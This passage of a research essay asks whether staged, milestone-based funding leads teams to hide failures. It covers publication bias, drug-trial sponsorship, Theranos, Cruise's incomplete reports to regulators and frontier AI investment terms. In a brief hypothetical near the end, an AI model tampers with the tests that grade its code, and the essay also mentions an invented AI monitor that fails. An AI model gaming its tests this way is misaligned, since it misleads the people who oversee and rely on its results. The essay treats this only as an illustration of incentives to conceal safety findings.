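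Both comparisons concern whether the drugs worked, so they are more like finding that a safety method failed than finding that a system is dangerous. The evidence on harms is more limited. Turner and colleagues mention their earlier finding that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely and inconsistently with the FDA's information.

### What 100,000 articles can show

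Most fields have no equivalent of the TESS archive or the FDA's files, but researchers can still check whether the published literature contains more successes than is plausible.

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to read 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals. In an earlier test on several hundred articles, the model missed fewer details than trained graduate students did. About 40,000 of the articles used statistical inference. Among their abstracts, 94% reported at least one significant result, 18% reported at least one null result, and only 1.7% reported null results alone.

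To judge how strange this is, Briggs and colleagues estimate how many null results political scientists should be getting. Earlier work suggests that a typical test in the field has only a 25% chance of detecting a real effect. If three-quarters of the hypotheses are true, which is a generous assumption, then 75 out of 100 tests involve real effects, and about 19 of those tests detect them. The other 25 tests produce about one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. That makes about 20 significant results and 80 null ones.

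A study with five independent tests would then find no significant result about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). For such studies to make up less than 2% of the literature, each can have only about a 4% chance of being published with an abstract that mentions any of its null results. This assumes that every study with a significant result gets published and reports it in the abstract, which makes those studies about 26 times as likely to appear.

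This is a far stronger filter than the one at TESS, where strong results were about three times as likely as null results to be published in the first period. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. A political scientist whose main hypothesis fails can focus the abstract on a secondary finding that succeeded, and the language model would then record a success. Franco and colleagues would have counted the same paper as a published null result. Researchers at TESS also had large samples, and null results are easier to publish when the study could have detected a real effect.

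The estimate of 26 depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly. If political scientists test true hypotheses more often than assumed, or with better data, fewer null results are missing. The results of several tests in one paper may also be correlated. Briggs and colleagues tried many combinations of assumptions, and the chance that a study with only null results would appear in the literature as one stayed below 10%.

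Null-only abstracts did not become more common over time, making up 1.8% of statistical articles in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024. The share was 6.3% when researchers had registered their study in advance, and it reached 13% in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Researchers who choose to register a study may already be more willing to report null results, so these differences don't show that registration increases null reporting.

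### Authors, journals and readers

The FDA's files and the political science abstracts don't show whether authors never submitted the missing results or journals rejected them. The TESS studies can separate the two, and they suggest that results go missing because authors don't submit them.

In the first TESS study, once researchers had written a paper, its result had no significant effect on whether it was published. For the later period, Moniz and colleagues found that journals eventually accepted 82% of submitted papers with significant results and 81% of those without. But before that stage, researchers had left 28% of the null results unwritten and had written up another 15% without submitting them.

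Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen believed they had no chance of publishing it, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples than those that had produced the null results.

Researchers in other fields are similarly pessimistic. *The state of null results*, a white paper by the publisher Springer Nature, describes a 2024 survey of 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. Among those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of the online edition, reports that 82% of all respondents thought journals were less likely to accept null results. Yet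 58% of those who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results said a journal had accepted their most recent one.

That acceptance rate is hard to interpret, because the survey didn't ask how often the same people's other papers were accepted. The rate also doesn't show how much effort acceptance can take. A medical researcher in Denmark described sending a paper to 11 more journals over two years after an initial rejection, and having to make its message less negative before one accepted it. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer the survey, as the white paper acknowledges, and Springer Nature itself sells publication in journals that accept them.

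Equal acceptance rates don't prove that journals are impartial, either. If authors expect editors to dislike null results, they may submit only the most convincing ones. Impartial journals should then accept those papers more often than papers with positive results, so an equal rate would hide a bias against null results.

An experiment can avoid this problem by holding everything except the result constant. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to judge short descriptions of invented studies. One described a trial in which 594 students from poorer families each received $8,000 towards college and another 594 received nothing extra. Half of the economists who saw it read that the money raised the share completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, while the other half read that the increase was 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.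 The sample size and margin of error were the same in both versions.

The economists put the chance of publication 14 percentage points lower for studies with null results, a reduction of about a quarter. They also rated these studies as less important and lower in quality. Journal editors penalised null results about as much as doctoral students did, so inexperience can't explain the pattern. When the description said that experts had predicted a large effect, making a null result more surprising, the economists put its chance of publication another 6 points lower.

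Chopra and colleagues found part of the reason in a second experiment with doctoral students and early-career researchers. Participants rated null results as much less precise than significant ones, even though they had seen the same margin of error for both. In the college example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 points for the null result and from 0.9 to 12.3 for the significant one, so the two intervals are equally wide. A reader could reasonably object that the null result doesn't rule out a useful effect, but not that it is less precise.

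Only 3.4% of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and they predicted how journals would treat invented papers. Evidence from real submissions is mixed. Chopra and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal, which found that an unusually high number of results were already just past the threshold for significance when authors submitted them, and that reviewers then also favored papers with significant results.

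Authors therefore seem to do most of the filtering, partly because they expect others to penalise them. The same expectation could affect grants, because academics who review papers also review funding applications. If they mistake a null result for weak work, a team that reports one may look like a worse investment, even to a funder with no milestones in its contracts. In the Springer Nature survey, an American physics professor reported losing a grant because of a paper they had published showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. One person's account can't establish why the funder withdrew, or how often this happens.

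Some researchers in the survey also reported a more direct form of pressure. Of the 1,489 who thought null results were important but had never tried to share their own, 9% said their institution or funder did not permit it. The question didn't separate institutions from funders.

### What company sponsorship adds

The best-studied financial influence on research results is sponsorship by a company that sells the product being tested. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Its literature search ended in 2015.

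| Outcome | Likelihood in company-sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result favors the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusion favors the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Result on harms favors the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

If half of independently sponsored studies found that a product worked, the first row would imply that about 64% of company-sponsored studies did. The row on harms is the most relevant to negative safety findings, but it is almost uninformative because its interval includes both a large bias in the companies' favor and a substantial one against them.

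Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and were more likely to report properly keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83), which is consistent with softening bad news.

Cochrane concludes that sponsorship by the manufacturer leads to more favorable results. The evidence for a link is good, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so the cause is harder to establish. A company might leave unfavorable results unpublished. It might also pay for large trials only after early tests have gone well, or compare its drug with a weak alternative. In either of the last two cases, a team could report every result and still produce an unusually favorable record.

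Sponsorship also differs from milestone-contingent funding. A manufacturer wants its own drug to succeed whether it pays the researchers in one sum or in instalments. A government agency that funds work on AI monitors has no product to sell and may want to know as soon as possible that a monitor fails, but the team still has a reason to hide the failure. The Cochrane review provides some evidence about the influence of funders who want good news, as many investors in AI companies do, but it can't show what happens when only the recipient wants good news.

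### Stage gates at NIH and DARPA

Two large US agencies have long experience with stage gates. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, offers phased awards such as the R61/R33. A team submits one application for both phases and proposes milestones for the first, such as showing that a new blood test detects a disease in stored samples. Towards the end of that phase, NIH staff compare the team's progress with the milestones and decide whether to fund the second. They also consider the agency's priorities and budget, so a team can meet its milestones and still be refused. A team that passes doesn't have to compete against new applicants.

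The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, usually divides a programme into phases and sets numerical targets for each. Several teams often work on the same problem. At the end of a phase, a programme manager reviews the results and makes a "go/no-go" decision about which work continues. Later phases are commonly contract options that DARPA can decline. In some programmes, a separate laboratory runs the tests, so a team can't choose which scores the programme manager sees.

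Independent tests make it harder to hide a failure from the funder, but they don't ensure that anyone else hears about it. Suppose a government laboratory had tested the invented monitor on the newer model and found the 58% detection rate. The programme manager would know, and might end the project. The six researchers would then look for other jobs, and nobody would pay them to write up the failed method. Another team could spend two years on the same idea. A stage gate can therefore keep a failure out of the public record even when everyone has been honest.

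Milestone-contingent funding could also have the opposite effect. A team that must submit a report at month twelve has to analyse its data and write something down, which many of the TESS researchers never did. If the agency publishes those reports, or requires the team to, more failures would become public than under a grant that ends without requiring a report.

None of the studies described so far measured either effect. Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E comes closest, but it counted research outputs, which can't show how many failures went unreported.

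Moniz and colleagues compared researchers who had won TESS funding with applicants whom TESS had turned down, many of whom ran their experiments anyway, usually on cheaper samples. The rejected applicants left 41% of their null results unwritten, compared with 28% for the funded researchers, so funding was not associated with more unwritten null results. But the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), the funded projects had better data, and no payment depended on the results in either group.

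### The comparison that would answer the question

A funder could measure the effect of milestones by varying the terms of its own grants. It would first select the projects and record each team's planned tests and its own estimate of its chance of success. It would then randomly assign half of the teams to receive their second tranche only if the method reached its target, and the other half to receive it for running and reporting the planned tests, whatever the results. Both groups would be offered the same total.

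The funder would also need to learn the results without relying on the teams, or it would miss the failures they don't report. An outside laboratory could rerun the planned tests on a sample of projects from each group. Two or three years later, the funder could calculate the share of failures that each group had reported to it and the share that had become public. These shares may differ, since a team can report a failure to its funder without publishing it.

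A trial has to randomly assign teams to funding terms before they choose their methods, because the terms may affect that choice. Manso's model predicts that teams will avoid risky methods if an early failure ends their funding. The group with result-based milestones might then have fewer failures to report. Researchers who counted only published failures would then mistake this caution for suppression.

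Such an experiment would have to be large. TESS's funded and rejected applicants differed in how many of their null results went unwritten, with 28% in one group and 41% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that big at the usual 5% threshold, a study would need about 207 null results in each group. If 43% of projects ended in a null result, as they did among TESS's funded researchers in the later period, each group would need about 480 projects, while the first round of the Alignment Project funded just over 60.

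A single alignment funder could therefore detect only a very large effect. Several funders could pool their grants, or a larger agency such as NIH could run the experiment across many fields. A cheaper option would be to study a funder that introduced stage gates partway through a programme, and compare what happened to its failed projects before and after the change. A similar funder whose terms stayed the same would serve as the control. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because reporting habits can change for other reasons, as they did at TESS without any stage gates.

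## Do start-ups hide bad news when the next investment depends on progress?

If milestone-contingent funding leads people to hide failures, start-ups should be among the easiest places to see it. When a start-up runs out of money, it usually closes, and its founders and staff lose their jobs and are left with worthless shares, whereas a professor who loses a grant usually stays employed.

### Why investors pay in stages

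Venture investors usually fund a year or two of work at a time, either in tranches set out in one contract or in rounds that the company negotiates separately.

In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) tested explanations for staged funding on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Venture investors concentrated on young and high-technology companies, where founders know far more than outsiders do. They also monitored companies in industries with heavy research spending and few physical assets more often.

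Investors therefore stage funding most heavily where bad news is easiest to hide. If heavily staged companies were found to hide more failures than others, the staging might not be the cause, because investors may have chosen it for companies whose work was already hard to inspect.

An invented example shows what investors gain from paying in stages. A venture fund can back start-ups that each need $10 million. One in five will succeed and return $40 million, and the rest will return nothing. If the fund pays every company in full, it gets back an average of $8 million for each $10 million it spends. If it first pays each company $2 million, learns which will fail, and pays the remaining $8 million only to the others, its average cost per company falls to $3.6 million (2 + 0.2 × 8), which leaves an average profit of $4.4 million.

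If half of the failing companies pass as successes for long enough to collect the other $8 million, the fund's profit falls to $1.2 million per company. The profit disappears if about 69% do. An investor who pays in stages therefore has a strong financial reason to look for hidden failures.

Staging can make a project more expensive even when everyone is honest. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models a company that can run its project more cheaply if it raises more of the money at the start. But its investors then give up the option to wait and see how the project goes, and they have more money at risk if the founders' interests differ from theirs.

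### Small companies and weak cancer drugs

Drug development provides the best systematic evidence on how young companies treat bad news. A new drug must pass through three phases of human trials. Phase I mostly tests safety on a few dozen people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III may involve thousands of patients. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one.

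Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They called a company "early stage" if its annual revenue was below $30 million. These companies typically had no drugs on the market and only one or two in development, whereas the mature companies had many.

Guedj and Scharfstein expected managers with a single drug to be too reluctant to abandon it. They cite an estimate that an average Phase II trial cost $23.5 million. If a successful trial would be worth $235 million to shareholders and an abandoned drug is worth nothing, the trial is worth running for shareholders when its chance of success is at least 10%. But managers who give up their only drug may lose their jobs and the value of years of specialised knowledge. If they value avoiding that loss as much as $11.75 million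 of the company's money, they will go ahead whenever the chance is above 5%.

The trials fitted this prediction. The table divides the early-stage companies by whether they held at least $30 million in cash.

| Type of company | Drugs that entered Phase I | Moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
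| Early stage, less cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Early-stage companies moved more drugs into Phase II than mature companies did, and those drugs did worse. Tumors shrank in about 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. Of the drugs that moved to Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature companies.

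Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for the idea that early-stage companies were choosing riskier drugs, which fail more often but earn more when they succeed. Their drugs were about as novel as the mature companies' drugs, and controlling for novelty and market size barely changed the results. The early-stage companies' successful drugs also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year on the market against $204 million for the mature companies' drugs, though only seven of the early-stage companies' drugs had reached the market.

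The companies with more cash had the worst record, the opposite of what one would expect if the need to win the next investment were driving the behavior. They could pay for a Phase II trial without persuading anyone to fund it. Companies with less cash were more likely to need outside money. They took fewer drugs forward, and those drugs did better. A difference as large as 7 of 28 against 1 of 31 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). The finding is consistent with the main argument for staged funding, that having to ask for more money stops weak projects early.

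However, the amount of cash each company had was not random. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that companies may raise more cash when share prices in their industry are high, and that investors may be less careful then. The study also left out 65 drugs from private companies, partly because venture capital raised separate questions, so it provides little direct evidence about companies whose investors pay in tranches.

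The study also covers alliances, another kind of outside funding, in which a large pharmaceutical company typically pays for development in return for the right to sell the drug. About 62% of the early-stage companies' drugs were part of an alliance. These drugs were about as likely to move to Phase II as drugs that early-stage companies developed alone, which is some evidence that experienced partners were no more likely to stop weak drugs.

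Pushing a weak drug forward is also different from hiding its results. Guedj and Scharfstein took their figures on tumors from summaries that researchers had submitted to a medical conference, so these disappointing results were public. They couldn't find results for some trials, either because the trials weren't finished or because the conference never published a summary. Managers may also have believed in their drugs.

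Another explanation is that companies find it hard to abandon a project after putting a lot into it. Guenzel and Liu (2023) provide evidence for this in *Excess Commitment in R&D*. Companies were more likely to take a drug to the next phase when the previous trial had been unexpectedly delayed, or when exchange rates had unexpectedly raised its cost. A change in exchange rates has no bearing on whether a drug works, so it shouldn't make the drug look more promising. People who can't admit a failure to themselves may report it too late without intending to deceive an investor.

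### Final trials with too many successes

*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looked for signs of concealment in trial results. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Adda and colleagues collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 Phase II and Phase III trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Each p-value was for a trial's primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked.

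Adda and colleagues found no cluster of barely passing results in the registry, as there should be if companies were nudging disappointing results just over the threshold. Other researchers have found such a cluster in academic journals. But in Phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest, the number of results jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some results that missed the threshold never reached the registry. Less important outcomes showed no meaningful jump, which fits the idea that companies were responding to what was at stake.

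Companies also reported a higher share of significant results in Phase III, the phase that matters most to the FDA, than in Phase II (70.6% versus 45.7%). For universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, the share was about 35% in both phases.

Part of the rise has an innocent explanation. Companies drop many drugs that do badly in Phase II, so the drugs that reach Phase III should be better than average. To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of the Phase II trials and looked for later Phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a drug's Phase II results affected its chance of continuing, and used this to predict how many Phase III results should be significant.

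For the ten largest companies, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points between the phases. Dropping weak drugs explained all but 3.4 points, and that remainder could easily be due to chance. For the other companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, of which 18.4 remained unexplained. These companies had also been less selective, as Guedj and Scharfstein would predict, so their weaker drugs should have produced fewer successes in Phase III.

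On a rough calculation, the smaller companies would have to withhold just over half of their non-significant Phase III results to produce an excess of 18.4 points through omission alone. If 70% of their reported results were significant, close to the figure for the whole industry, the predicted share would have been about 52%. Out of 100 results, 52 would then be significant and 48 would not. The companies would have to withhold about 26 of the 48 to raise the reported share to 70%.

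That seems too many for omission alone to explain. The prediction assumes that a drug will perform about as well in Phase III as in a similar Phase II trial, after adjusting for factors such as the number of patients. But smaller companies may have improved their trials between the phases in ways the data don't capture. Adda and colleagues found no sign of widespread manipulation in the registry as a whole, and they regard their findings about smaller companies as exploratory.

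Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may gain more from misreporting and have less reputation to lose if someone exposes them. But "smaller" means any company outside the top ten, which includes some very large businesses. The pattern held when they moved the dividing line as far as the top 20, but they didn't examine how any of the companies raised money, so the unexplained results could come from established firms that never needed a venture investor.

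Another way to look for hidden bad news is to follow drugs after a company licenses them to somebody else. If sellers know about problems that buyers can't see, licensed drugs should fail more often than those a company develops itself. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with two studies finding that licensed drugs did worse and one finding that licensing improved the chance of success.

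None of these studies observed what a company told its investors. Court cases and official investigations can show that, but only for companies already accused of wrongdoing.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, in 2003. The company said its own small analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to offer the tests in its stores, and the first store began doing so in September 2013. Walgreens eventually put about $140 million into Theranos and later sued to recover the money.

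Theranos's analyser wasn't ready. In a 2018 complaint, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleged that the company never used its latest model on patients and used an earlier one for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered. Theranos ran most of the others on other manufacturers' commercial machines, some of which it had modified to accept small samples, or sent them to outside laboratories.

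Offering blood tests in stores made Theranos's technology look finished. Investors put more than $700 million into the company between late 2013 and 2015. The SEC alleged that Theranos had misled them with demonstrations of its analyser and false claims about its business. It said the company told investors that its 2014 revenue would exceed $100 million, when its operations brought in little more than $100,000. Holmes and Theranos settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations.

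Holmes's criminal trial covered much of the same evidence. She admitted there that she had added drug companies' logos to reports about Theranos's technology, which made it appear that those companies had endorsed the findings. This is a clear example of the window dressing that Cornelli and Yosha model. In January 2022, the jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her on the four counts concerning patients and couldn't agree on the other three. The judge sentenced her to just over 11 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. A separate jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, of defrauding both investors and patients.

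Theranos's funding did depend on its technology appearing ready, and a court found that Holmes had obtained investors' money by fraud. Walgreens was paying for tests it could offer across the country, and the investors thought the company already had tests that worked. An honest account of the analyser in 2013 would have threatened both sources of money.

It is harder to say how much the timing of the payments contributed to the deception. Theranos had to keep raising money because its technology kept falling short, which gave it repeated occasions to mislead people. If investors had supplied all the money in 2003, Holmes would have had fewer such occasions, but investors would have had fewer chances to stop paying. The jury's verdict on whether she deceived investors doesn't show whether she would have been honest under other funding terms.

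### Cruise and SoftBank's second payment

Cruise, a driverless-car company in San Francisco, had a more explicit milestone. On 31 May 2018, its majority owner, General Motors (GM, 2018), announced that the SoftBank Vision Fund, a large technology investor, would invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. The fund would pay $900 million when the deal closed and the other $1.35 billion, subject to regulatory approval, when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment".

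Cruise began offering the public free rides without a safety driver in late January 2022. According to the Taipei Times (2022), GM said this obliged SoftBank to make the second payment, but SoftBank did not pay. Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* reported instead that Cruise had not yet reached the milestone, which it described as deploying vehicles in a ride-sharing business.

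The disagreement may stem from different wording. GM's announcement referred to cars that were ready for deployment, whereas Weil, the law firm that advised SoftBank, describes a payment due once Cruise achieved commercial deployment. Free rides could meet GM's description but not Weil's.

GM soon made the question irrelevant. In a regulatory filing, GM (2022) disclosed that on 17 March it had agreed to buy SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion, and that it would invest $1.35 billion in Cruise to replace the commitment SoftBank had made in 2018. The sale closed the next day, and Cruise started charging for driverless rides that June.

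The accident happened on 2 October 2023, more than eighteen months after SoftBank left. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The vehicle's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the vehicle tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The fullest account of what followed comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise submitted the firm's findings to a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). According to the findings, an engineer told colleagues about the second movement at 3:45 the next morning. By the time Cruise met officials later that morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, which was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting.

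Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, or California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. They then waited for questions about the dragging, but the regulators asked none. City officials, who saw the whole video that afternoon, did ask about it.

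The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to explain by a bad connection. A timeline that the software engineer Luu compiled from Quinn Emanuel's findings shows that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 pm on 3 October. At 2:37 pm it filed a written report that left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the accident. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 2 November, nine days after California had suspended its permit for driverless cars.

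Cruise told reporters even less, showing them a video that ended before its own vehicle hit the woman. Its communications staff had also written a statement that the vehicle stopped immediately after the impact. They didn't know then that this was wrong, but Cruise kept giving reporters inaccurate information well into the afternoon, after its leaders had learned that the vehicle had dragged her.

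Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent one regulator the full video on the same day. It blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, "us versus them" attitude to regulators and misunderstanding of its obligations to them. Executives had also been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. Quinn Emanuel did not list funding as a cause, but it was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

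Federal prosecutors took a harsher view. Liedtke (2024) reported the criminal inquiry in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation into the gruesome Cruise robotaxi*, the day after Cruise released the findings. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise kept to these terms for three years.

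The admission settles the company's legal responsibility but doesn't explain why its employees acted as they did. The SoftBank milestone can't have been the reason, because no payment from SoftBank was outstanding in October 2023. Cruise was under more general commercial pressure. It wanted to expand in San Francisco and other cities, which required permits and public trust, and one senior executive wrote on the night of the accident that the company was "under siege". Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a safety failure while it was trying to grow, but the case isn't evidence that milestone payments lead companies to do so.

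The fine was about 0.04% of the $1.35 billion that SoftBank had once promised. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. By the end of the year, Cruise had cut 24% of its workforce and replaced much of its senior leadership.

### How common is this, and can investors prevent it?

Theranos and Cruise are well known because their concealment failed. These two cases can't show what share of start-ups hide bad news, since nobody knows how many others hid it successfully or how many reported a failure and closed. Luu thinks the conduct Quinn Emanuel criticised is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. That is one engineer's impression, but companies caught in scandals may differ from others mainly in how closely they were investigated.

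Investors can check a start-up's claims before they pay. They often negotiate seats on the company's board, and they can ask for raw data or hire experts to repeat a test. Even a cheap check may be enough to raise doubts. Bill Maris, who ran Google's venture capital arm, told Business Insider in 2015 that the firm had declined to invest in Theranos after a member of his team went to a Walgreens and took the company's blood test. He said the visit made it easy to see that things might not be as they seemed.

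Such checks protect the investor who makes them. Maris's firm kept its money, while patients continued to rely on Theranos's results. An investor who already owns part of a company may also want a weak project to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that venture capitalists may push a drug with poor prospects into a later trial because a company with a later-stage trial is easier to take public. The temptation is greatest for young funds, which need early successes to raise money themselves.

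## What must frontier AI companies achieve to receive their investors' money?

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, also raise money in tranches, and theirs run to tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both signed such deals with companies that also sell them computing power. The public conditions concern revenue, computing capacity and stock market listings. None mentions safety, but the companies have blacked out several of the most important terms.

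### Amazon and OpenAI

On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the SEC, sets out two tranches. Amazon had to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. It must buy another $35 billion when OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. Amazon can pay some or all of the $35 billion sooner. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

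Under the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI must notify Amazon if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs, and Amazon then has five business days to buy all the remaining shares. If OpenAI plans a listing, Amazon must pay four weeks after receiving notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its prospectus, whichever is later. The $35 billion would therefore normally arrive shortly before the listing.

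Amazon blacked out the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event. GeekWire noted that The Verge and others had speculated that it means achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone is something else. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so his remark doesn't rule out a deal that pays out at AGI.

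US rules let a company leave out contract terms that it keeps confidential and considers immaterial to its own investors. Amazon has a market value of about $2.8 trillion, so $35 billion is about 1.25% of the company. The same milestone could matter far more to OpenAI's staff, who may be deciding whether to delay a model that would help reach it.

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Six months later, Anthropic published the underlying contracts when it applied to list on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), published by the trade site PPC Land, reports that the contracts let Google make the $30 billion depend on revenue targets,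 which Anthropic had blacked out.

Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that every dollar Google spent on the option would reduce a separate financing facility by the same amount. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports from the final prospectus that Google used the whole option when Anthropic listed in November. If the facility is the $30 billion commitment and Anthropic had not yet drawn on it, $20 billion remains.

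Press reports said up to $20 billion more from Amazon depended on commercial milestones. The filings suggest that Amazon, not Anthropic, has to reach at least some of them. According to an earlier article by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026 describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Rijo also found that Amazon's funding depends on units of capacity, though Anthropic blacked out the numbers.

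If this is the money described in press reports, Anthropic can't obtain it by hiding a bad test result, because the milestone is a delivery by its supplier. Anthropic would still need enough customers to justify using the extra capacity.

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, some of which became non-voting preferred stock in early 2026, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). It put in another $10 billion in the second quarter, as Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reported. It is unclear how much of this, if any, counted towards the $20 billion.

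| Investor and recipient | Already invested, or due on a fixed date | Further money | What releases it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, OpenAI | $15 billion due on 31 March 2026 | $35 billion | A US listing or undisclosed milestones; Amazon may also pay early | Filed contract |
| Google, Anthropic | $10 billion announced in April 2026; $10 billion at the listing | Up to $30 billion, apparently reduced by the $10 billion paid at the listing | Performance targets, which Rijo identifies as revenue | Press reports and a trade-press reading of filed contracts |
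| Amazon, Anthropic | $18 billion by mid-2026 | Up to $20 billion | "Commercial milestones" in press reports; computing capacity delivered by Amazon in filings | Press reports and summaries of filings |

Other suppliers' money also depended on the listing going ahead. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy a combined $16 billion of shares, with the purchases to close immediately after the public offering.

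### Could a safety failure stop a payment?

Amazon doesn't have to pay OpenAI unless several conditions hold. OpenAI must not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself, and it must have any necessary regulatory approvals. Its chief executive or chief financial officer must also certify that what OpenAI told investors in the main share purchase agreement is still true. For most of those statements, an error matters only if it could reasonably be expected to have a "Material Adverse Effect".

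A safety failure might make one of the certified statements false if it badly damaged OpenAI's business. It might also count as a "Specified Event", which appears to suspend Amazon's duty to pay until the event ends. Amazon blacked out the definition of that term, so these events may have nothing to do with safety.

OpenAI must report a Specified Event within two business days of its senior management learning of it. This is the opposite of the contract that Levitt and Snyder recommend, because OpenAI gets nothing for the warning and could lose $35 billion. Because the deadline starts only when senior managers know, they would have a reason not to ask about an unwelcome test result that might count as a Specified Event, and their staff would have a reason not to tell them. Nothing in the contract shows that anyone has acted on these incentives.

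### How a bad finding could reduce revenue

Even if no payment depends directly on safety, a bad finding can reduce revenue by delaying a model's release. Suppose an investor will pay a company $10 billion if it earns $20 billion in the last quarter of the year, and the company expects to earn $20.4 billion. In October, its testers discover that a new model tampers with the tests that grade its code. Fixing the problem delays the release by three weeks, and the company loses $300 million in sales each week. Revenue falls to $19.5 billion, so the company misses the target.

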